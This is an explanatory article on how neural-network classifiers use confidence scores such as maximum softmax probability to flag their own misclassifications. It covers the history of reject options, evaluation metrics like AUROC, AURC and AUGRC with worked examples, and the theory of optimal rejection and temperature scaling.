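# How neural networks can flag their own misclassifications with confidence scores

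## The problem: telling a network's right answers from its wrong ones

Misclassification detection is the task of deciding, from a confidence score, whether a classifier's answer is correct. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" and "frog", or film reviews into "positive" and "negative". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples, and even good ones make mistakes on inputs much like the ones they learned from. A confidence score is any number, attached to an answer, that should be higher when the answer is correct.

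If the score works, the user can accept the high-scoring answers and hand the rest to a person or a slower model, the two options that *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) mentions. If it doesn't, errors go unnoticed. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident mistakes carry over into the next step.

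### From logits to a confidence score

For each input, a network produces one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. With K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, the softmax value of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph the logits 4.0 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and 0.5 for "frog". The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1.6, which sum to 76.3. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. The network predicts "cat", the class with the largest value, and that value, 0.72, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). MSP requires no extra computation, and researchers use it as the baseline for comparing other confidence scores.

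The formula doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.72 means a 72% chance that the photograph shows a cat. The exponential grows quickly, so a modest change in a logit can change MSP a lot. For example, if the "cat" logit rises from 4 to 6, MSP rises from 0.72 to 0.95. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributed many overconfident mistakes to this sensitivity, and reported an average MSP of 86% for the wrong answers of a handwritten-digit classifier. Scores can be far too high overall and still be useful, provided wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

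### Correct versus incorrect as a two-class problem

To test a confidence score, researchers first train a classifier and freeze it so that its answers no longer change. They then run it on held-out inputs, which it never saw in training. Each prediction gets a confidence score and is labeled correct or incorrect by comparing it with the true class. The specific classes no longer matter after this step, and researchers check only whether the score separates the correct predictions from the incorrect ones.

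*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) defines the detector as a rule with one threshold. The detector labels a prediction correct if its confidence score reaches the threshold, and misclassified otherwise. Ideally, some threshold would separate every correct prediction from every incorrect one.

In the basic version of the problem, the held-out inputs are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data and belong to the same set of classes. They have to be held out because deep networks often get nearly all of their training examples right, which leaves hardly any errors to study (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*).

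Freezing the classifier also ensures that every confidence score is tested on the same set of mistakes. The correctness label depends on both the image and the classifier, so two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different photographs and pose different detection problems. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a made-up comparison of three methods that output identical confidence scores but affect the classifier differently during training. The method that makes the classifier less accurate ranks as the best detector, because the score happens to catch the additional errors easily.

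Each prediction also has to be labeled either right or wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel left misclassification detection out of their speech transcription experiments because a transcript can be wrong to different degrees.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of the detector

Accuracy, the share of cases a detector gets right, is a very poor measure of a two-class detector when one class is rare. Errors usually are rare, because few people would deploy a classifier that was often wrong.

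Gogulapati's experiment used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. A detector that labels every prediction as correct would therefore be right 92.92% of the time while finding none of the errors.

A different detector might flag 1,000 of those predictions, 500 of which really are wrong. It would catch about 71% of the 708 errors and raise false alarms on 500 of the 9,292 correct answers. Most users would be glad to have it. But its 208 missed errors and 500 false alarms add up to 708 mistakes, so it has the same 92.92% accuracy as the useless detector.

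Accuracy becomes a more misleading measure of an error detector as the classifier improves. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was wrong on 1.69% of its test images, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been more than 98% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used measures that compare the scores of correct and incorrect answers across all thresholds.

Because errors are rare, held-out data also often contains too few of them to learn easily what mistakes look like. Of the 1,000 images that Gogulapati set aside for fitting combined scores, only 76 were misclassified.

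### Three questions about one prediction

Misclassification detection is closely related to two other problems, but a solution to one may not solve the others. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the differences with a hypothetical classifier trained to tell apes from bears.

Misclassification detection means using a confidence score to tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is given an ordinary photograph of a bear, of the kind it trained on, and labels it "ape". A good confidence score would be lower for this answer than for correct ones. The exact value, whether 0.6 or 0.9, doesn't matter as long as correct answers score higher.

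A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions with an MSP of about 0.8 are correct, and the same agreement holds at other levels of confidence. We can't check this with a single image. If the classifier correctly labels a photograph of an ape "ape" with an MSP of 0.8, we still can't tell whether 0.8 was the appropriate number until we count how many of all the predictions that scored about 0.8 were correct. Zhu and colleagues also give a stricter definition, which requires the probabilities for all the classes, not only the predicted one, to match the true frequencies.

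Confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank answers badly, or the reverse. Replacing every confidence score in Gogulapati's test with 0.9292 would make the scores perfectly calibrated on that test set, since 92.92% of the answers were correct. But they would be useless for finding errors, since they would all be the same. Halving every MSP would ruin the calibration but leave the order of the predictions unchanged. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that someone who only wants to filter out the least trustworthy answers needs a good ranking but not calibration. A person who has to weigh the score against other evidence does need calibration.

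Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to spot inputs that don't belong to any class the classifier knows. For example, a classifier that can only answer "ape" or "bear" will be wrong about a meerkat whichever it picks. The label to predict is "outlier" or "inlier", and it doesn't depend on the classifier's answer.

That leads to odd results if the aim is to catch errors. The misread bear from the first question is an inlier, so a confidence score does better on a standard OOD test by accepting it. If a kind of ape is missing from the training photographs, the classifier may well still recognise it as an ape. Jaeger and colleagues argue that whether to count such an image as an outlier is largely subjective, whereas whether the classifier got it right is not. Another reason to keep the two problems apart is that misclassified inputs tend to lie between known classes, while many unfamiliar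 ones lie far from all of them.

Which problem matters more depends on where the system is used. Zhu and colleagues argue that most inputs to a deployed system come from classes it knows, which would make ordinary misclassification the more common problem. That seems plausible for a factory camera, but less so for a system that accepts any image the public uploads.

### Early history

The idea of a machine that can decline to answer is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The full paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), uses the example of numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents. A read head turns each character into an electrical signal, and a separate channel for each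 possible character measures how well the signal matches. The right channel always has the highest output if the printing is perfect and the equipment is noiseless, but it may not if the printing is worn or smudged.

Chow described a simple safeguard that rejects a character whenever the second-highest output exceeds a set fraction of the highest. This amounts to a confidence score with a threshold. Chow also treated rejection as another possible decision, alongside the characters, and gave it its own penalty. The penalties for errors could differ too, since reading a four as an asterisk might do less harm than reading it as a nine. From these penalties and the statistics of the noise, Chow derived the best possible rules, including the one that makes the fewest errors for a given rate of rejection. Chow acknowledged that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to obtain.

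In the 1990s, speech recognition researchers worked on a problem closer to the present one. Young and Ward (1993), in *Recognition confidence measures for spontaneous spoken dialog*, aimed to measure confidence in the word strings that a recogniser produced. Young (1994), in *Recognition Confidence Measures*, explained that the recogniser's own scores were inadequate for this because they showed which transcription fitted a recording best, but not whether it fitted well. Young proposed subtracting the score of a second recognition pass, which matched individual speech sounds without requiring them to form words, and dividing the result by the word's length.

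Young tested this remedy in a way that would be familiar today. He ran a recogniser on 5,000 utterances, marked each output word as correct or incorrect against a transcript, and compared the distributions of scores in the two groups. At a threshold that rejected 5% of the correct words, the original scores caught 65% of the incorrect ones on average, and the adjusted scores caught 74%. On 1,000 utterances from new speakers, a later version caught 53% of the misrecognised words while rejecting 6% of the correct ones. Results varied widely between words. In Young's table, the method rejected every misrecognition of "pittsburgh" and none of "the".

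Young also tested the suspect words further to see whether the speaker had used a word missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. This resembles the modern distinction between misclassified and OOD inputs. In *A Comparison and Combination of Methods for OOV Word Detection*, Hazen and Bazzi (2001) called the methods for the two tasks "inherently different" and looked for ways to combine them.

Gillick, Ito and Young used an explicit correctness label in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* (1997). They labelled each recognised word 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, defined confidence as the probability of a 1, and fitted a statistical model to predict it from five clues. The most informative clue tended to be how many of the recogniser's 100 best transcriptions had the same word in the same place. Their measure mixed the quality of the confidence estimates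 with the recogniser's error rate, which made results from different recognisers hard to compare, and they left this problem for later.

Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997), in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, used a neural network to combine several sources of evidence about a word. Williams and Renals, in *Confidence Measures for Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition*, took confidence measures directly from the probabilities that a network assigned to speech sounds. Because errors were rare, they discarded correct words at random until they had 1,122 correct and 1,122 incorrect ones. Their best word-level measure counted competing hypotheses rather than relying on the network's probabilities alone. It was wrong 27% of the time on this balanced set, compared with 50% for a detector that always gives the same answer.

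Hendrycks and Gimpel brought the problem to deep learning in general. They called it "error and success prediction" and treated it as related to, but separate from, in- and out-of-distribution detection. They proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for both, tested it on images and text, and urged others to compare new methods with it. Ten years later, Shin and Kim still call MSP the canonical baseline.

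### Names for the task

Researchers didn't widely adopt Hendrycks and Gimpel's name for the problem, and no other name has become standard. Shin and Kim call it "failure prediction", as do Zhu and colleagues, who list "misclassification detection" and "selective classification" as other names. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses both "error detection" and "misclassification detection" for the same experiments.

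Some of the names have additional meanings. Selective classification usually means a whole system that answers when its score is high enough and abstains otherwise, so the classifier's accuracy counts as well as the quality of the score. The meaning of "failure detection" varies the most. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* it means finding misclassified inputs, but Jaeger and colleagues use it for catching wrong answers from any cause, including damaged images and classes the network never learned. Two papers on "failure detection" may therefore test their scores on different kinds of mistake.

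## How the quality of error flagging is measured

To test a confidence score, researchers record the score for each prediction and whether the prediction was correct, then summarize the results in one or two numbers. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can determine which confidence-scoring method ranks highest.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. The third, eighth and tenth are wrong. Two of the three errors are near the bottom of the list, as they should be, but the other has a score of 0.95. Much of the disagreement about measures is over how much such a high-confidence error should count.

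### Counting at one threshold

A threshold of 0.75 accepts the first seven predictions and flags the last three. Two of the three flagged predictions are errors, and so is one of the seven accepted ones. Two standard quantities describe the accepted group:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = accepted errors / accepted predictions

Coverage here is 0.7. Selective risk is 1/7, or about 14%, compared with 30% if the user accepted all ten predictions. The two numbers need to be read together, because accepting only the first prediction would reduce selective risk to zero but leave someone to deal with the other nine. Gogulapati therefore reports selective risk at fixed coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

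Coverage limits the accuracy that even a perfect confidence score can achieve. If a classifier is right on a share p of cases and the user accepts a share c (the coverage), accuracy among the accepted cases can't exceed p/c, a ceiling used in *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). If seven of ten predictions are correct, for example, a user who accepts eight must accept at least one error.

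Another common measure fixes the share of correct answers that the user keeps. The true positive rate is the share of correct predictions that the threshold accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of errors that it accepts. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) includes the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, among its measures:

FPR95 = accepted errors / all errors, at the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions

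With only seven correct predictions, the threshold has to accept all of them to reach 95%. The lowest-ranked of these is ninth on the list, so the threshold also accepts two of the three errors, and FPR95 is 0.667. A lower value is better. The measure suits a user who can tolerate very few false alarms, but it depends on a single point in the ranking. Without the ninth prediction, FPR95 would be 0.333.

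### Measuring the ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold at once. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is also a count of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong prediction:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct prediction scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

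Pairing each of the seven correct predictions with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. Two correct predictions score above the error at 0.95, six above the error at 0.70, and all seven above the error at 0.55, so AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714. A random score would give about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they admitted was debatable, that rates 0.7 to 0.8 as "fair".

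Every pair counts equally in AUROC, however rare errors are. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms for each error it catches. The area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, is more sensitive to this. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. Researchers commonly compute the area as an average precision:

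AUPR-Error = the average, over all errors, of the precision at the threshold that just flags that error

In the example, the first prediction to flag is the tenth, which is an error, so precision starts at 1. Catching the eighth, the next error, means flagging three predictions, two of them errors, for a precision of 2/3. Catching the last error, the third prediction, means flagging eight, for a precision of 3/8. The average of these three precisions is 0.681. A high value means a person reviewing the flagged cases wastes little time on correct answers.

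AUPR-Error is hard to compare between classifiers because random confidence scores get an AUPR-Error roughly equal to the classifier's error rate, which is 0.3 here. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, AUROC was lower on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, than on the ten-class CIFAR-10 (87% against 93%). But AUPR-Error was higher on CIFAR-100 (62% against 43%), because the classifier was wrong about four times as often there.

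### Averaging risk over all thresholds

A user who has to live with the accepted errors also cares how many errors the classifier makes in the first place. Selective risk depends on that as well as on the ranking. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, used it to build a measure of confidence scores at a time when researchers had not agreed on one. They sort the N predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and record the selective risk R_k after accepting k of them. The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average:

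AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

The table works this out for the ten predictions. Its last column belongs to a newer measure, AUGRC.

| Accepted | Lowest score accepted | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
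| 7 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Average | | | **0.187** | **0.12** |

AURC is about 0.187, and lower is better. Some of that is unavoidable, since a classifier with three errors has to accept them eventually. The best possible ranking would put all three at the bottom, so that selective risk stayed at zero for the first seven predictions and then rose to 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. That gives an AURC of 0.065. Geifman and colleagues subtract this best value to get the excess AURC:

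E-AURC = AURC − best possible AURC

Here it is 0.122. E-AURC is designed for comparisons across different problems, so a perfect ranking should score zero whatever the classifier's accuracy. For an error rate r, the best possible AURC can be approximated as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is very close on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images (0.04800, against an exact 0.04802) but poor on ten predictions, where it gives 0.050.

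Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, divide the accepted errors by all N predictions instead of only the accepted ones. They call the result generalised risk. It is the chance that a prediction is both wrong and accepted, which they call a silent failure. If G_k is the generalised risk after accepting k predictions, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve is

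AUGRC = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_N) / N

which is 0.12 in the example. Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that shows how AUGRC combines accuracy, a, with ranking:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

This is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and has a higher confidence score than the correct one. For the ten predictions it is 0.105, not 0.12, because it treats the curve as continuous instead of averaging over ten steps. The difference is the error rate divided by 2N, where N is the number of predictions, so it is negligible on a test set of 10,000.

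### When a method changes its own test

All of these measures are reasonable for comparing confidence scores on one frozen classifier. However, many methods change the classifier, for example by retraining it or averaging several networks, and this also changes which inputs it misclassifies.

Suppose a new training method leaves every score in the example unchanged but makes the ninth prediction wrong too. Nothing has improved. The classifier is simply less accurate. Yet four of the six summary measures get better:

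| Measure | Better if | Three errors | Four errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | higher | 0.714 | 0.833 | better |
| AUPR-Error | higher | 0.681 | 0.875 | better |
| FPR95 | lower | 0.667 | 0.250 | better |
| E-AURC | lower | 0.122 | 0.095 | better |
| AURC | lower | 0.187 | 0.208 | worse |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.12 | 0.14 | worse |

The extra error has a low score, so it is easy to catch. It also replaces a correct prediction that had been ranked below two errors.

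In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a DenseNet image classifier to 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then treated its 300 least confident correct answers as wrong. This raised AUROC from 93.71% to 98.08% and AUPR-Error from 43.36% to 91.64%, but worsened AURC from 0.438% to 0.605%. Changing just 20 of the 10,000 answers raised AUPR-Error by nine points. Ding and colleagues warn that AUROC and AUPR therefore give researchers an incentive to make classifiers less accurate, and they recommend AURC instead.

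The problem also arises unintentionally. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that differences in AUPR between models were often about as large as the differences in their classification performance, which made it hard to tell whether a model detected errors better or just made more of them. Jaeger and colleagues report that AUPR-Error typically peaks at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most errors.

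Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROC and AUPR for misclassification detection can't be compared directly between models. They don't object to such comparisons in many OOD tests, where the unfamiliar inputs are the same for every model.

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view. It compares hundreds of models with very different accuracies and uses AUROC because AUROC "normalizes" those differences. Random confidence scores do get an AUROC of 0.5 whether the classifier is right 60% or 95% of the time, whereas their AURC would change a great deal. But the extra error in the example shows that the normalisation is incomplete, because AUROC also depends on which errors the classifier makes.

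The two sides are partly answering different questions. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence scores separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, which may be what a researcher comparing architectures wants to know, but it doesn't establish which model a hospital should install. Reporting accuracy beside AUROC at least lets readers see when a model with a high AUROC has low accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues object that readers then have no obvious way to weigh one against the other, and they propose AURC as the main measure because it combines the two in a single number.

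### The argument over confident errors

Three of the four researchers who made that proposal later joined Traub in arguing against AURC. Their main complaint is that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted predictions, so one error raises it sharply when few predictions have been accepted. In the example, accepting the third prediction raises selective risk from zero to 33%.

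An error in position t adds (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) / N to AURC. The error at 0.95 adds 0.143, more than three quarters of the total, while the one at 0.55 adds only 0.01. Moving the error at 0.95 up two places, to the top of the list, would raise AURC by 0.150, while moving the error at 0.70 up two places would raise it by only 0.031. Both moves put an error ahead of two more correct predictions, so they reduce AUROC by the same amount, and each raises AUGRC by 0.02.

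Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

1. It should depend on both the classifier's performance and the quality of the ranking.
2. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed.
3. It should reflect how far the ranking is from the best one, as AUROC does by counting pairs.
4. It should work with any confidence score, including scores that don't come from the classifier's own output.
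5. It should allow other definitions of error besides right or wrong, since plain accuracy is a poor guide when some classes are rare.

By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five criteria. AUROC ignores how accurate the classifier is and can't handle degrees of error. AURC takes accuracy into account, but it can improve when the ranking gets worse.

Rearranging the ten predictions shows how that can happen. If the errors were the fifth, seventh and eighth predictions, accuracy would still be 70%, but AUROC would fall from 0.714 to 0.667. AUGRC would worsen from 0.12 to 0.13, but AURC would improve from 0.187 to 0.166, because the first four predictions would now be correct. Ding and colleagues had proved that AUROC's curve and AURC's curve agree for two models of equal accuracy if one model is at least as good at every threshold. Neither arrangement meets that condition. With the new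 one, a user who accepts four predictions gets no errors instead of one, but a user who accepts seven gets two instead of one.

AURC therefore isn't obviously wrong in such cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as an estimate of the selective risk a user should expect if the target coverage were picked uniformly at random. That includes very low coverages, where a single confident error does ruin the results. Traub and colleagues reply, in effect, that selective risk describes a system after someone has chosen a threshold, and that averaging it over all possible thresholds is misleading about the system as a whole.

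The practical evidence from Traub and colleagues is more persuasive. On CIFAR-10, they compared a score from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains the network to output an estimate of its own uncertainty, with one based on repeated runs of a network with random parts switched off. Deep Gamblers had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but the worse AURC. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused this result. When they looked at the most confident errors for both methods, they found ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. AURC gives such errors the most weight, so it may partly be measuring mistakes in the labels.

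They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using the FD-Shifts benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the Deep Gamblers score rose from eighth to third. But on all six original in-distribution test sets, the same score or tied scores came first under both measures.

Later papers have adopted parts of the argument without settling it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes AUGRC as a refinement that reduces the bias toward low coverage. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, cite the criticism but keep AURC. They show that, with unlimited data, AURC equals the error rate with each error weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions whose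 confidence is no higher than that error's. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69 and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, compared with 0.5 and 0.99 in AUGRC. Zhou and colleagues also find that the usual estimate of AURC is generally biased on a finite test set but converges to the true value as the test set grows.

Jiang and colleagues point out that reporting AUGRC alongside AUROC adds no independent evidence when comparing confidence scores from the same frozen classifier. Accuracy is identical for all the scores, so under the formula for AUGRC, their values can differ only if their AUROC differs. The two measures must therefore rank the scores in the same order.

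AUGRC is therefore most useful when the classifiers differ, but its formula then sets a trade-off between accuracy and AUROC that users may not share. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, gaining one percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC about as much as gaining three points of AUROC. This weighting makes sense if every silent failure is equally bad and the threshold has not yet been chosen. Otherwise, the selective risk at the intended coverage is more informative. As of November 2026, AURC remains in use, and Gogulapati reports it with AUROC.

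### Ties, cut-offs and costs

Two papers can also report different AURCs for the same data. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the risk-coverage curve with straight lines, which gives 0.172 for the ten predictions instead of 0.187. This difference shrinks as the test set grows, but tied scores can distort the AURC at any size. If all ten predictions had the same confidence, software would report the best possible AURC, 0.065, if it listed the errors last, and 0.629 if it listed them first. Gogulapati avoids this by using the risk expected under a random order within each tied group, which would give 0.3.

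AURC also depends on the range of coverage over which it is averaged. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study of language-model reasoning that didn't state this range. The original study reported the same AURC, 0.311, for a yes-or-no flag and for a more detailed count. Stopping the average at the flag's coverage of 73.7% would explain the match, but the study's figure for a perfect ranking didn't fit that explanation. The reproduction computed AURC with and without such a cutoff and broke ties at random 50 times.

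A more basic limitation is that some errors do more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC and E-AURC even though one makes harmful errors at the confidence ranks where the other makes minor ones. The same is true of any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUROC and the right-or-wrong version of AUGRC. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the right-or-wrong label with a number for each error's harm, which both selective risk and generalised risk allow, but they first have to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is.

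## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Every measure described so far improves as wrong answers move down the ranking. Both the score and the inputs affect how far down they can go, because a classifier will sometimes get a photograph wrong if it is too blurred to identify, whatever score it receives. Working out the best possible score helps separate these two effects.

### The best rule for rejecting an answer

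Chow's penalties for errors and rejections lead to a simple rule if all errors are equally bad. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and c for a rejection, where c is between 0 and 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) calls this the zero-one-c loss. Suppose also that we know the true probability of each class for every input x, meaning the share of inputs exactly like x that belong to that class. Let p(x) be the largest of these probabilities.

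Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 − p(x), while rejecting costs c. Answering is cheaper if 1 − p(x) is less than c, and the two options cost the same if they are equal. This gives Chow's rule:

accept if p(x) ≥ 1 − c, and reject otherwise.

Taking the cheaper option for each input also gives the lowest average cost, so no other rule can do better.

If the photograph with an MSP of 0.72 for "cat" really has a 0.72 probability of showing a cat, answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.28, where an error has a loss of 1. If asking a person has a fifth of the loss of an error, c is 0.2 and the photograph should go to the person. If it has a third, the network should answer. With three classes, the most probable class always has a probability of at least 1/3, so rejecting is never worthwhile if c is above 2/3.

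Zhu and colleagues state the rule in terms of p(x), the true probability of the most probable class, which assumes that the classifier always picks that class. A frozen network sometimes picks another class, but the argument still works if we replace p(x) with q(x), the true probability that the network's answer is correct. For example, if a photograph shows a dog with probability 0.99 and the network answers "cat", then p(x) is 0.99 but q(x) is at most 0.01. The user should reject that answer even though the photograph is clear.

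The best confidence score is therefore q(x), even before anyone has chosen a cost. The expected accuracy of the accepted answers is the average of their q(x), so accepting the inputs with the highest q(x) gives the lowest expected selective risk at every coverage. Ranking inputs by q(x) also gives the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate, and therefore the highest achievable AUROC.

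If the softmax values were the true probabilities, the network would always pick the most probable class and MSP would equal q(x), which would make it the ideal score. MSP would still be ideal if its values were wrong, as long as it ranked inputs in the same order as q(x).

A user with a fixed cost needs even less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this for two classes and a cost of 0.2. Once we know that the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, we can answer "positive", and it makes no difference whether the exact value is 0.88 or 0.96. A method can therefore learn which side of the threshold an input falls on without estimating any probabilities. (Chow's rule doesn't carry over to OOD detection, where the best rule compares how common an input is inside and outside the known classes.)

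### Errors that no score can single out

Suppose a network receives 100 identical blurred photographs, 65 taken of cats and 35 of dogs. Its best answer is "cat" every time, and 35 of those answers will be wrong. A good confidence score can show that each answer has a 35% chance of being wrong. But identical inputs get identical scores, so no score can show which 35 answers are wrong. Real photographs are rarely identical, but the same problem arises whenever their differences are unrelated to the class.

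This limits every ranking measure. For example, a large test set might contain equal numbers of clear photographs, with q(x) = 0.95, and blurred ones, with q(x) = 0.65, and nothing else that helps to predict errors. The network is right 80% of the time, and the ideal score ranks every clear photograph above every blurred one. Its AUROC is only 0.734, because some clear photographs still produce errors and most blurred ones produce correct answers. At 50% coverage its accuracy is 95%, whereas a perfect ranking would reach 100%. A mediocre AUROC may therefore result from a poor score, or from ambiguous inputs on which no score could do better.

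Which errors a network can detect depends on the input it receives. With a sharper camera, the network might have classified the blurred photographs correctly. Wrong labels in the test set also limit detection, because they can make a correct answer count as an error for reasons unrelated to the photograph.

Rabanser and Papernot looked for this effect in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add labels from human annotators to the CIFAR photographs, to find images people disagreed about. The network's accuracy at a given coverage was lower when there was more disagreement. This fits the theory, but images people find ambiguous may also be harder for the network in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the unavoidable part.

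When an error comes from the network rather than from a doubtful input, as when it calls a clear photograph of a dog "cat", a better score could in principle detect the error with near certainty. In a two-class problem, that score could also correct the error, since any answer that is probably wrong should be switched to the other class. After these switches, every answer would be at least as likely to be right as wrong, and the remaining errors would all be on doubtful inputs. With 100 classes, knowing that "cat" is probably wrong still leaves 99 alternatives, so a detector can be very good at finding errors without identifying the right answers.

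### Calibration and ranking

Ranking measures depend only on the order of the confidence scores. Applying a strictly increasing function f, which always gives a larger output for a larger input, to every score preserves this order. A threshold of f(t) on the new scores accepts the same predictions as a threshold of t on the old ones, so coverage, selective risk and the true and false positive rates stay the same. AUROC, AUPR-Error, FPR95, AURC, E-AURC and AUGRC therefore stay the same too.

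This is why halving every MSP would ruin the calibration without changing which errors are caught. For the same reason, recalibrating an overconfident network with a strictly increasing function can't help it find more errors.

The function has to be strictly increasing because flat stretches create ties. Histogram binning is a calibration method that groups similar scores and replaces each one with the accuracy of its group. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Both can give the same value to predictions that had different scores. Rabanser and Papernot list both methods among those that preserve the order, but later correctly warn against histogram binning because it destroys the order within each group.

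With only one group, every prediction would get the same score, the network's average accuracy. The 0.9292 in the earlier example was a score of this kind, perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.

### Why temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to calibrate a network after training. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's answer does not change.

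Temperature scaling preserves the order of the logits within each input, so it is easy to assume that it also preserves the order of MSP between inputs. With three or more classes, it may not:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −10) | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| (3, 1.4, 1.4) | 0.712 | 0.925 |

The reason is easier to see if we write MSP in terms of the gaps between the largest logit and the others. If the gaps are g_1, g_2 and so on, then

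MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−g_1/T) + exp(−g_2/T) + …)

The input with logits (3, 2, −10) has one close rival, with a gap of 1, and one distant rival, with a gap of 13. The input with logits (3, 1.4, 1.4) has two rivals, each with a gap of 1.6. At T = 1, the close rival adds 0.368 to the first input's denominator, and the second input's two rivals together add 0.404 to its denominator. At T = 0.5, these contributions are 0.135 and 0.082. Lowering the temperature shrinks the contribution of more distant rivals faster, and in this example the order of the two contributions flips at a temperature of about 0.87.

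With two classes, each input has a single gap between its logits, so the input with the larger gap has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) at any temperature. With more classes, the ranking of inputs by MSP depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits at very low temperatures, and on the average gap between the top logit and the others at very high temperatures.

Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example, but argue that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because two inputs have equal MSP only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't follow, because the pair in the table has equal MSP at only one temperature but is in the reverse order at every lower temperature. How often swaps happen has to be measured experimentally, and Zhu and colleagues found changes in AUROC of up to about two percentage points.

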